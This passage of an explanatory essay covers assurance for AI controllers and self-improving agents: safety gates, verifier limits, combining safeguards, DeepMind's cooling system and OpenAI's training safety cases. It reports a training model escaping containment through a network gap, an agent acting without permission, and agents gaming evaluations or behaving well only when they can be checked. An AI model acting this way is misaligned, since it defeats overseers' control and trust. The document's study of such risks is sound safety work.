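W is always at least as large as the measured difference in average reward, so when ε is 1 or more, the certified gain can't be positive, however good the candidate is. The rule's small tolerance can also admit a slightly negative result. Choosing ε well is essential, but the operator may learn its true value only after several updates. The operator also can't use the test samples to detect a change that starts months later, such as the company's decision to move work.

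Sengupta takes the statistical components from published work and acknowledges that their combination has no safety proof when the agent generates its own updates and data. The live coding experiments omitted this gate because it took too long to run, so they provide no evidence that the penalty works in practice.

### Scrivens's limits and what the verifier knows

The preprint *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (Scrivens, March 2026) makes a much stronger claim about error budgets. It considers a gate that decides whether each proposed change is safe. For proposal *n*, the gate accepts an unsafe change with probability δₙ and a safe one with probability TPRₙ. Scrivens wants the sum of the δₙ to stay finite, so that total risk is bounded, and the sum of the TPRₙ to grow without limit, so that the gate never effectively stops accepting changes.

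The main theorem says that a gate based on classification can't achieve both if its allowances shrink at a rate such as 1/*n*². It assumes that safe and unsafe changes overlap in the features that the classifier sees. The theorem follows from an inequality:

TPRₙ ≤ C × δₙ^β, with β between 0 and 1

C and β depend on how much the two groups overlap. As the allowed risk shrinks, the chance of accepting a safe change must shrink too. In one example, the groups' averages differ by one standard deviation and the values of δₙ add up to 1 over a million proposals. If a safe change were available each time, the best classifier would accept about 87 of the million. Scrivens compares this with a "verifier" that never accepts an unsafe change and accepts half of the safe ones, or about 500,000.

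The theorem assumes that the overlap between safe and unsafe changes doesn't keep shrinking, so it doesn't necessarily rule out long chains under the Statistical Gödel Machine, even though that system's allowances can also shrink as 1/*n*². Collecting more evidence can reduce the overlap, and Wu and colleagues' formula requires more evidence for later updates. With a 5% budget spread over ten updates, under Scrivens's formula a gate can accept on average about 0.6 of ten safe changes when the averages for safe and unsafe changes are one standard deviation apart, and 6.6 when they are three apart. If the features are averages from independent tests, nine times as many tests would triple the separation.

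The verifier gets its advantage from what it already knows:

- It starts with a controller that someone has already proved safe.
- It has a fixed list of scenarios to which that proof applies.
- It knows the controller's safety margin *m*, the smallest distance from danger in any of those scenarios.
- It has a valid limit L on how much the controlled system's behaviour can change for each unit of change in the controller's weights.

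The verifier accepts any controller whose weights lie within *m*/*L* of the original. Suppose engineers have proved that a network keeps the server hall at or below 27°C in every listed scenario, leaving a margin *m* of 5°C. If moving the weights by one unit can raise the peak temperature by at most 10°C (*L*), every network less than 0.5 units away is safe in those scenarios. The argument is valid, but it doesn't cover a new heatwave or a network trained from scratch with very different weights.

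It also doesn't show that the system can keep improving. Scrivens's "utility" counts safe changes that the gate accepts, even if they make the controller worse. A verifier could accept a million variations of the original network, all within 0.5 units of it and none more efficient. Before the system can move further, someone has to prove that a new starting controller is safe and measure its margin.

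The contrast between classifiers and verifiers is therefore misleading. A rule that accepts every network within a known safe distance is also a yes-or-no classifier. It avoids the theorem because safe and unsafe changes don't overlap within that distance when it is measured over all the weights. A classifier with the same information could do the same. The result is better evidence for giving a gate good information than for preferring one type of gate.

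Scrivens also tested the verifier on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. An altered model counted as "safe" if its error measure for predicting text stayed below twice the original value. All 50 altered models inside the approved distance passed, but from those passes alone, the failure rate could still be as high as about 6%. The claim of zero unsafe acceptances rests instead on L, which Scrivens estimated from samples and multiplied by five as a safety margin, but did not prove to be a true upper limit.

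### A measured score that rises while performance falls

Even a gate that never misjudges its own score can approve a harmful series of updates. Moser and colleagues construct one with 2*k* tasks and a time limit for each. The first program solves every task, but always too slowly for the test to count it. Each update makes one task fast and causes another to fail. With 20 tasks, the results are:

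| Updates accepted | Solved within the time limit | Solved if given enough time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 20 |
| 1 | 1 | 19 |
| 5 | 5 | 15 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 |

Every update raises the measured score by one, so the test accepts it, but the true score falls by one each time because the test can't distinguish a slow success from a failure. No program in the chain tries to deceive the test or refers to its code. An error budget doesn't help, since every acceptance is correct by the stated measure.

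In the server hall, five successive networks might each save another percentage point of energy and add 24 compressor starts a day. Daily starts would rise from the incumbent's 12 to 132, which would cut a compressor's rated life from 23 years to about two. No single 30-day trial would include a failure.

Moser and colleagues recommend occasional longer evaluations that run long enough to count slow successes. The operator could test every new controller for 30 days, and once a year compare the latest version with the original on energy, equipment wear and repairs. Agents could still learn the schedule and produce updates whose problems appear just after each review. Moser and colleagues leave open how quickly performance could decline in that case.

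### Conditions for handing over AI development

These methods keep an evaluator outside the chain. Some researchers have asked when people could safely hand over the evaluator's work too, including deciding how to make later AI systems safe.

In *How Might We Safely Pass the Buck to AI?* (2025), Joshua Clymer sets two conditions for handing safety research over to AI agents. The agents must be at least as good at the work as the people they replace, and developers must have strong grounds to trust them with it. People then have to judge only agents with roughly human abilities, and those agents take responsibility for the more capable systems that follow. This is more manageable than proving in advance that a vastly more capable system will be safe.

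Capability is hard to establish for the parts of the job that matter most. An agent may match experts at running experiments but be worse at recognising that an experiment asks the wrong question. Bowkis and colleagues' argument about errors that reviewers don't notice applies here. Matching human researchers also may not be enough, because they might fail at the same task. The trust condition is hard to meet because agents earn their record under supervision but need to be trusted when nobody can check them.

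Trust can also decline over generations. If each handover independently had a 95% chance of preserving it, the chance of preserving it through all ten handovers in a series would be about 60%. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, describes a more hopeful possibility, in which sufficiently well-behaved agents start inside a self-correcting "basin". They notice and repair their remaining faults, so later generations move closer to what people want.

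Whether faults accumulate over generations depends partly on the share that each generation repairs. Suppose an agent has eight hidden faults, and each generation repairs half of its faults and introduces one new one. The average number falls to 5, then 3.5, and eventually approaches 2. If each generation repairs only a tenth of its faults, the number rises towards 10. Both cases start with eight faults, so showing that today's agent has few faults isn't enough to establish that its successors will too. The argument that successors will correct inherited faults also depends on the agents wanting to correct themselves, being able to recognise what needs correcting, and having enough time to do it before they hand over more power.

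A fault in the agent's own judgement could break the second assumption. If the agent designs controllers using a thermometer that reads 2°C low, it will "correct" an accurate successor until it agrees with the thermometer. Goel and colleagues found that AI judges favour models that make mistakes similar to their own, which suggests a similar risk for research agents. Outside measurements can reveal the thermometer's error, but many questions in safety research have no comparable measurement to check the answers against.

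Joe Carlsmith's *Can We Safely Automate Alignment Research?* (2025) distinguishes between evaluating an agent's outputs and evaluating the process that produced them. Output evaluation examines the research itself, for example by rerunning an experiment or checking an argument. Process evaluation looks at how the agent was trained, how it behaves on similar tasks, and whether its motives or methods give reason for concern.

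Output evaluation has the advantage that a sound proof is sound even if its author is untrustworthy. But it fails when people can't tell good work from bad, or can't check the work as fast as it arrives. Process evaluation can cover such work, but only if an agent that behaves well on tasks people can check also behaves well on the rest. An agent that recognises which tasks people can check could behave well only on those.

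The cooling operator can rely mainly on outputs, because each new controller has to pass the acceptance test, whichever agent designed it. If the agent delivers one controller a week and each live trial lasts 30 days, the operator can test only 12 of the year's 52 controllers by running one trial at a time. The other 40 can wait, though this wastes some energy. An AI developer whose competitors adopt every new system within a week will lose much more by waiting, and will have a strong incentive to accept evidence about the process instead.

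## How the safeguards depend on one another

The operator of the server hall now has limits on what the network can output, a proof about the room's temperature, a record of test days, and a monitor with the incumbent as its fallback. No single one of these justifies the switch. Together they support an argument in which each has a different job:

1. Every way the network could cause serious harm runs through the outputs that the interface permits.
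2. Within the operating domain, the model behind the invariant is true, so no sequence of permitted outputs can take the room past 32°C.
3. Within the domain, the network saves energy and keeps other damage, such as compressor wear, acceptably low.
4. If conditions leave the domain, the monitor detects this early enough for a working fallback to take over.
5. So the operator is justified in relying on the network for the stated use and period.

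Premises 1 to 3 apply when conditions are inside the domain and premise 4 applies when they are outside it, so together the four premises cover all conditions. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) finds the same pattern in the car-safety standard ISO 21448, under which engineers should define a domain, detect when the system has left it and then trigger a safe fallback.

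| Premise | Main source of evidence | What has to come from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| 1. All routes to harm covered | Restricted interface: tests and logs show that only the twelve set-points leave the network | A list of the ways in which set-points could do harm |
| 2. Model true in the domain | Invariant: the proof turns a warming rate and a starting time into the 30°C rule | Measurements of both, repeated after any change to the hall |
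| 3. Performance adequate | Performance guarantee: test days in each temperature band | Maintenance records, for damage too slow for a trial to reveal |
| 4. Departure detected in time | Independent monitor: drills in which engineers fake a departure and time the response | Evidence that the incumbent can recover from states the network creates |

The list of harms in the first row is the least certain item. Bloomfield and Rushby caution that even the best methods for identifying hazards can be imperfect.

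The premises also depend on one another. The proof assumes that the network can't touch the backup cooling, which the interface has to ensure. The monitor's deadline depends on the warming rate in the proof's model. Engineers often leave out such links. Al-Refai and colleagues found little integration of formal verification with monitoring during operation, whether in power systems, autonomous vehicles, high-performance computing or communication networks. In the server hall, a monitor could provide the link simply by measuring the warming rate every day and comparing it with the 0.5°C a minute in the proof.

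### Removing one safeguard at a time

One way to find out whether the operator needs all four safeguards is to remove each in turn and leave the other three in place.

The backup and the alarm both depend on the interface to limit which settings the network can change. Suppose the network can also set the temperature at which the backup starts. Starting the backup later saves energy, so the search settles on 31.5°C. When a burst of work heats the servers, the room warms by another 2°C before the backup begins to cool it, and reaches 33.5°C. If the network can change the alarm settings as well, the alarm may not alert the operator.

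Without the invariant, the monitor still works, but nobody has calculated when it must act. Suppose the operator sets the alarm at 31°C, just under the limit. The monitor hands control to the incumbent within a second, but the incumbent needs six minutes to bring enough chilled water to the hall. By then the room, warming at 0.5°C a minute, has reached 34°C. The operator would have needed a worst-case calculation for the hall to know that the alarm should be set at 29°C or below.

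Without the performance guarantee, the network may waste energy. Suppose it lets the room drift up to 30°C on hot afternoons, and the backup uses three times as much energy as the incumbent's ordinary cooling. If the backup runs for a share *x* of the time, energy use relative to the incumbent is:

0.88(1 − x) + 3x

This passes 1 when *x* is about 5.7%, so about 80 minutes of backup cooling a day cancels the saving. Frequent use is also dangerous, because the proof assumes that the backup always starts. With one failure per 1,000 attempts, 100 halls will have about one failed start a year if each needs the backup once a month, and 36 or 37 if each needs it every day.

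In the final case, there is no monitor. The operator adds a row of servers in month five and nobody updates the shield. The room can now warm by 0.8°C a minute and reach 33.2°C, as in the earlier calculation. A monitor that logged the warming rate would probably have recorded 0.6 or 0.7°C a minute on a busy afternoon before the worst case arrived. It could then have returned control to the incumbent until engineers lowered the temperature at which the backup starts.

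### The joint probability

The safeguards combine in two ways, and the arithmetic differs.

The argument depends on all four premises. If the operator has a 5% doubt about each, and the doubts are independent, the chance that all four are true is 0.95⁴, or about 81%. Shared causes that make premises tend to fail together raise that chance, because they leave more cases in which none fails. However the failures are related, the chance that at least one premise is false is between 5% and 20%.

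For a single harm, several safeguards may each get a chance to stop it, and then shared causes hurt. A network with a hidden tendency to overheat the hall has to get past the acceptance test, the shield and the monitor. Suppose each misses 10% of such harmful cases. If the misses are independent, all three miss together in:

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1% of cases

Now suppose that a common cause defeats all three in 2% of cases. Each safeguard still misses 10% overall, so in the other 98% of cases it misses (0.10 − 0.02)/0.98, or about 8.2%. The total is:

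0.02 + 0.98 × 0.082³ ≈ 2.05%

That is some 20 times the figure for independent safeguards, and nearly all of it comes from the common cause. The operator can spend money on improving this arrangement in several ways:

| Change | Harmful cases that every safeguard misses |
|---|---|
| None | 2.05% |
| Halve each safeguard's miss rate to 5%, same common cause | 2.00% |
| Add a fourth safeguard that misses 10% and shares the common cause | 2.00% |
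| Halve the common cause to 1% of cases | 1.07% |
| Add a crude fourth check that misses half of all cases, independently of the others | 1.03% |

A crude check that lacks the other safeguards' weakness is therefore more useful than an accurate one that shares it. Nobody knows the 2% in advance, so the operator has to look for whatever the safeguards have in common.

| Shared element | How it defeats several safeguards | A check that does not share it |
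|---|---|---|
| Specification | The test, shield and monitor all use the room's average temperature, so all three pass a hall with one overheated rack | Ask server engineers what damages servers before showing them the requirement |
| Simulator | Its warming rate is too low, and engineers use it for the test, the shield's threshold and the monitor's alarm | Heat an empty hall on purpose and measure |
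| Sensor | One misplaced thermometer supplies every safeguard | Read the servers' built-in sensors |
| Base model | One language model writes the test, reviews the results and interprets the alarms, and even different models tend to make the same errors | Use conventional software and engineers for at least one of these jobs |
| Research agent | The agent that built the network also chose the test weather and wrote the monitor's code | Give these jobs to people who take no instructions or material from the agent |

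A safeguard can itself be the common cause. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a fire-suppression system, which reduces one hazard but introduces others because it can fail. Suppose each backup in the server halls draws 300 kilowatts. If all 100 start on the same hot afternoon, they need 30 megawatts at once. If that trips the site's power supply, every hall loses its cooling together, even though each shield worked exactly as proved.

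Engineers can find some shared causes of failure by deliberately introducing faults. They might shift a thermometer's reading by 2°C, or feed the monitor an old recording, and count how many safeguards respond. These tests only cover faults that somebody has thought of.

### Should the weakest component decide?

Konrad and colleagues propose a rule for decisions of this kind. They score a deployment on six components, with 1 for present and sufficiently documented and 0 otherwise:

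- domain coverage, the share of real use that falls inside the authorised domain
- verifier strength, whether someone can check the outputs
- monitoring maturity, whether failures and drift after release come to light
- accountability clarity, whether a named party is responsible
- contestability, whether affected people can obtain reasons and appeal
- revocation readiness, whether triggers and procedures for withdrawal exist in advance

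The overall result is the minimum of the six scores, so a policy that scores zero on any required component is not authorised. Suppose the cooling operator has everything except a written trigger for withdrawing the network. The simple average is 83%, but the minimum is 0, so the network stays off. Konrad and colleagues allow a weighted average alongside the six scores, but never in place of them, because very different gaps can produce the same average. If all six scores are 1, the operator may deploy the policy but does not have to.

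The rule suits the joint argument in one respect, because a larger energy saving can't make up for a fallback that doesn't work. But yes-or-no scores are coarse. If the outdoor temperature exceeds 35°C for 100 hours a year, 98.9% of the network's decisions fall inside its domain, which would probably earn a 1 for domain coverage even though the remaining 1.1% are the hottest hours of the year. All six components could also score 1 even if the evidence for them depends on a single thermometer.

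Engineers can weigh evidence in an assurance case, which matters most when several pieces of evidence support the same premise. Suppose they start with even odds that the hall's true warming rate is below 0.5°C a minute. A heating test gives a result that is five times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. A separate calculation from the building plans gives a result that is four times as likely if the claim is true. Alone, these would raise confidence to 83% and 80%. If their errors are independent, together they raise the odds to 20 to 1, or about 95%, whereas relying only on the weaker result would leave confidence at 80%.

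But weighing evidence leaves room for judgement, and a long document can hide a missing piece among a lot of good evidence. Bloomfield and Rushby want assessors to subject a case to "dialectical examination", in which people argue against it. It is sensible to weigh the evidence within each premise without letting a strong premise compensate for a weak one. Even then, confidence in the whole argument can be lower than confidence in its weakest premise, and never higher, as the 81% figure for four 95% premises shows.

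### DeepMind's cooling system

Google's data centres are a real case close to the invented one. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, first built a system that recommended cooling settings, which operators applied by hand. The operators found this laborious and asked for automation. In August 2018, DeepMind and Google announced that an AI system was controlling the cooling directly in several data centres.

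Every five minutes, neural networks received a snapshot from thousands of sensors and predicted how different combinations of actions would affect energy use. The system then chose the actions that would use the least energy within a set of safety constraints. Several safeguards surrounded that choice:

- The system discarded actions when it had low confidence in its own predictions.
- It checked the chosen actions against constraints that the data-centre operators had defined.
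- The local control system at each site checked the instructions again, against its own constraints.
- Control could pass to conventional rules and heuristics, and operators could make that switch at any time.

DeepMind also limited the system to a narrower operating range than it might have, accepting smaller savings. The reported improvement over the earlier controls still grew from 12% at launch to about 30% after nine months, as the system learned from more data. The policy therefore kept changing while the outer checks stayed in place, much as a fixed acceptance test can stay in use through a series of research agents.

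The two layers of checking would protect against a corrupted instruction or a fault in the cloud software. But if the same people supplied both lists of constraints, a hazard they overlooked would be missing from both. The announcement gave no bound on the failure rate, and the savings figures come from the company itself.

Later published results come from other buildings. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes live trials that DeepMind and Google ran with the building-controls company Trane at two facilities, with savings of about 9% and 13%. These trials support the general approach, but they are little evidence about whether Google's own halls kept the 30% savings.

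### Safety cases before training runs

Unlike a cooling network, which can do no damage until someone connects it to a building, a general-purpose agent can act on real systems while it is still in training. On 20 September 2026, a model in training at OpenAI used a gap in the network settings to get limited internet access, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days.

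Eight days after that incident, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed making the safety argument earlier, with structured safety documentation in place before anyone continues a frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a model attempts tasks and gets a higher score for succeeding. Ideally, the documentation would be a safety case, which is an assurance case about safety. OpenAI calls this an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that the rigour of aviation or nuclear power is hard to match when each new level of capability brings new complexity. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, tie safety cases to deployment in a given context, so a case for training has to treat the training run as that context.

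The documentation has three technical parts, as 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, reports:

- Alignment training: developers repair tasks that reward cheating, and track whether the model recognises tests and changes its behaviour.
- Containment: they harden the isolated environments where the model runs, attack them to find gaps, and keep records that nobody can alter.
- Monitoring: a system designed to miss few known kinds of misbehaviour raises alerts, and the run pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time.

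Containment corresponds to a restricted interface, and monitoring with an automatic pause corresponds to a monitor with a fallback. Alignment tests provide some evidence about performance. None of the three has a counterpart to the 30°C proof, because nobody has a model of everything a frontier agent might do with a gap in its containment.

Most of the checking is internal. Someone other than the case's author looks for flaws in the case and writes a dissent report, and the training team has to respond. A research head or vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist then review the case, and each can veto the run. The guidelines also give an internal oversight body and auditors access to the documents. If a new problem undermines the case, a plan to pause every affected run takes effect.

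The same arithmetic applies to three vetoes as to three safeguards in a row. The reviewers read the same document, work for the same company and face the same competitors, so their mistakes are unlikely to be independent. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, would also give vetoes to the board and members of the technical staff, so that the vetoes aren't concentrated at one level of management. He also doubts that completing every item on the checklist would make a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. The joint argument gives one reason to agree, because premise 1 requires covering every route to harm and a checklist covers only those its authors listed.

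OpenAI has since extended the approach. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* noted that the September guidelines covered only reinforcement learning, not internal or public deployment. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described safety cases as a process already introduced, with a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before public release. OpenAI relies more on isolation and monitoring during training, and more on the model's alignment and system-level controls once the model has wider access. OpenAI has also built a control that can stop further model output within 35 seconds of a command, IT之家 reports. The control sits in the shared infrastructure and doesn't depend on each research job's own code, which removes one shared cause of failure. The 35 seconds don't include the time needed to notice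 a problem and give the command.

Also in November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, to complement its safety cases. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo will place six people in the company for four months. They will examine whether training rewarded subversion, whether strong tests bring it out, whether models have attempted it in internal use, and whether monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. Apollo can publish unfavourable findings, but OpenAI may request the removal of confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion. Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. thezvi welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman,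 OpenAI's chief executive, had pledged.

A dissent report is only useful if employees feel free to dissent. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni write that OpenAI abruptly dismissed them from its safety and alignment staff, and that their former colleagues are now afraid to speak openly. Wang had co-led the safety-case programme. This is the account of three people in a dispute with their employer, and it doesn't establish why OpenAI dismissed them. But if employees are afraid to speak openly, that fear could weaken the dissent report, the internal reviews and the outside assessors' interviews at the same time.

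No outside authority has to approve these cases yet. A later proposal by Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, would have companies show that they have adequate safeguards each time a model is about to pass a set capability threshold. The proposal doesn't say who would enforce the thresholds or what governments would do, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Its measure of capability is based partly on perplexity, which is how well a model predicts text. InfoCom adds that outsiders can't verify OpenAI's published values because those values come from the company's internal code.

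### When the policy has no defined domain

The joint argument is often harder to make than it is for the server hall. For a general-purpose policy, such as an AI agent that writes code, sends messages and operates other software, every premise may fail. Users can ask the agent for almost anything, so no one can state the conditions under which a test record applies or tell when the agent has left them. Harm can come through any program or person the agent reaches, and there is no short list of states it must avoid.

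Some agents may also have no safe fallback. The cooling network can hand over to 200 lines of code that have run the hall for years, but if an agent has managed a company's accounts for a year, perhaps nobody left at the company knows how to take over. Stopping an agent halfway through moving a database may do more damage than letting it finish. On this view, the four safeguards justify trust only in policies that were not very worrying to begin with.

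Konrad and colleagues would reply that approval is for specific uses, so the same model might be acceptable for low-stakes drafting but prohibited from making medical diagnoses on its own. Each use needs its own interface, tests, monitor and fallback, and if nobody can supply these, the use is not approved. If a general-purpose model controlled the cooling through the same twelve set-points, the 30°C proof would hold for it as it does for the small network.

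Granting authority task by task works well where software enforces the boundary of each task, but much less well where the boundary is an instruction. OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra partly because the model went ahead with tasks without asking permission and sometimes turned to outside tools even when that might be unsafe, according to Wall Street Journal reporting quoted by thezvi. Approving a policy for one task offers little protection if the policy can decide to do another. Many of the most valuable uses, including open-ended research, are also hard to divide into tasks with narrow interfaces, so granting authority task by task may amount to refusing it for those uses.

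Separately approved deployments can also interact. Suppose the operator lets one general-purpose model control the cooling in one deployment and schedule maintenance in another, and each use passes its own review. One week, the model schedules work on the servers' temperature sensors for the hottest afternoon, because the technicians are free then. The cooling deployment loses its independent monitor on the day it is most likely to leave its domain, even though neither deployment has exceeded its authority. A rule against servicing those sensors while the model controls the hall would prevent this, but someone has to compare the two approvals to see that it is needed.
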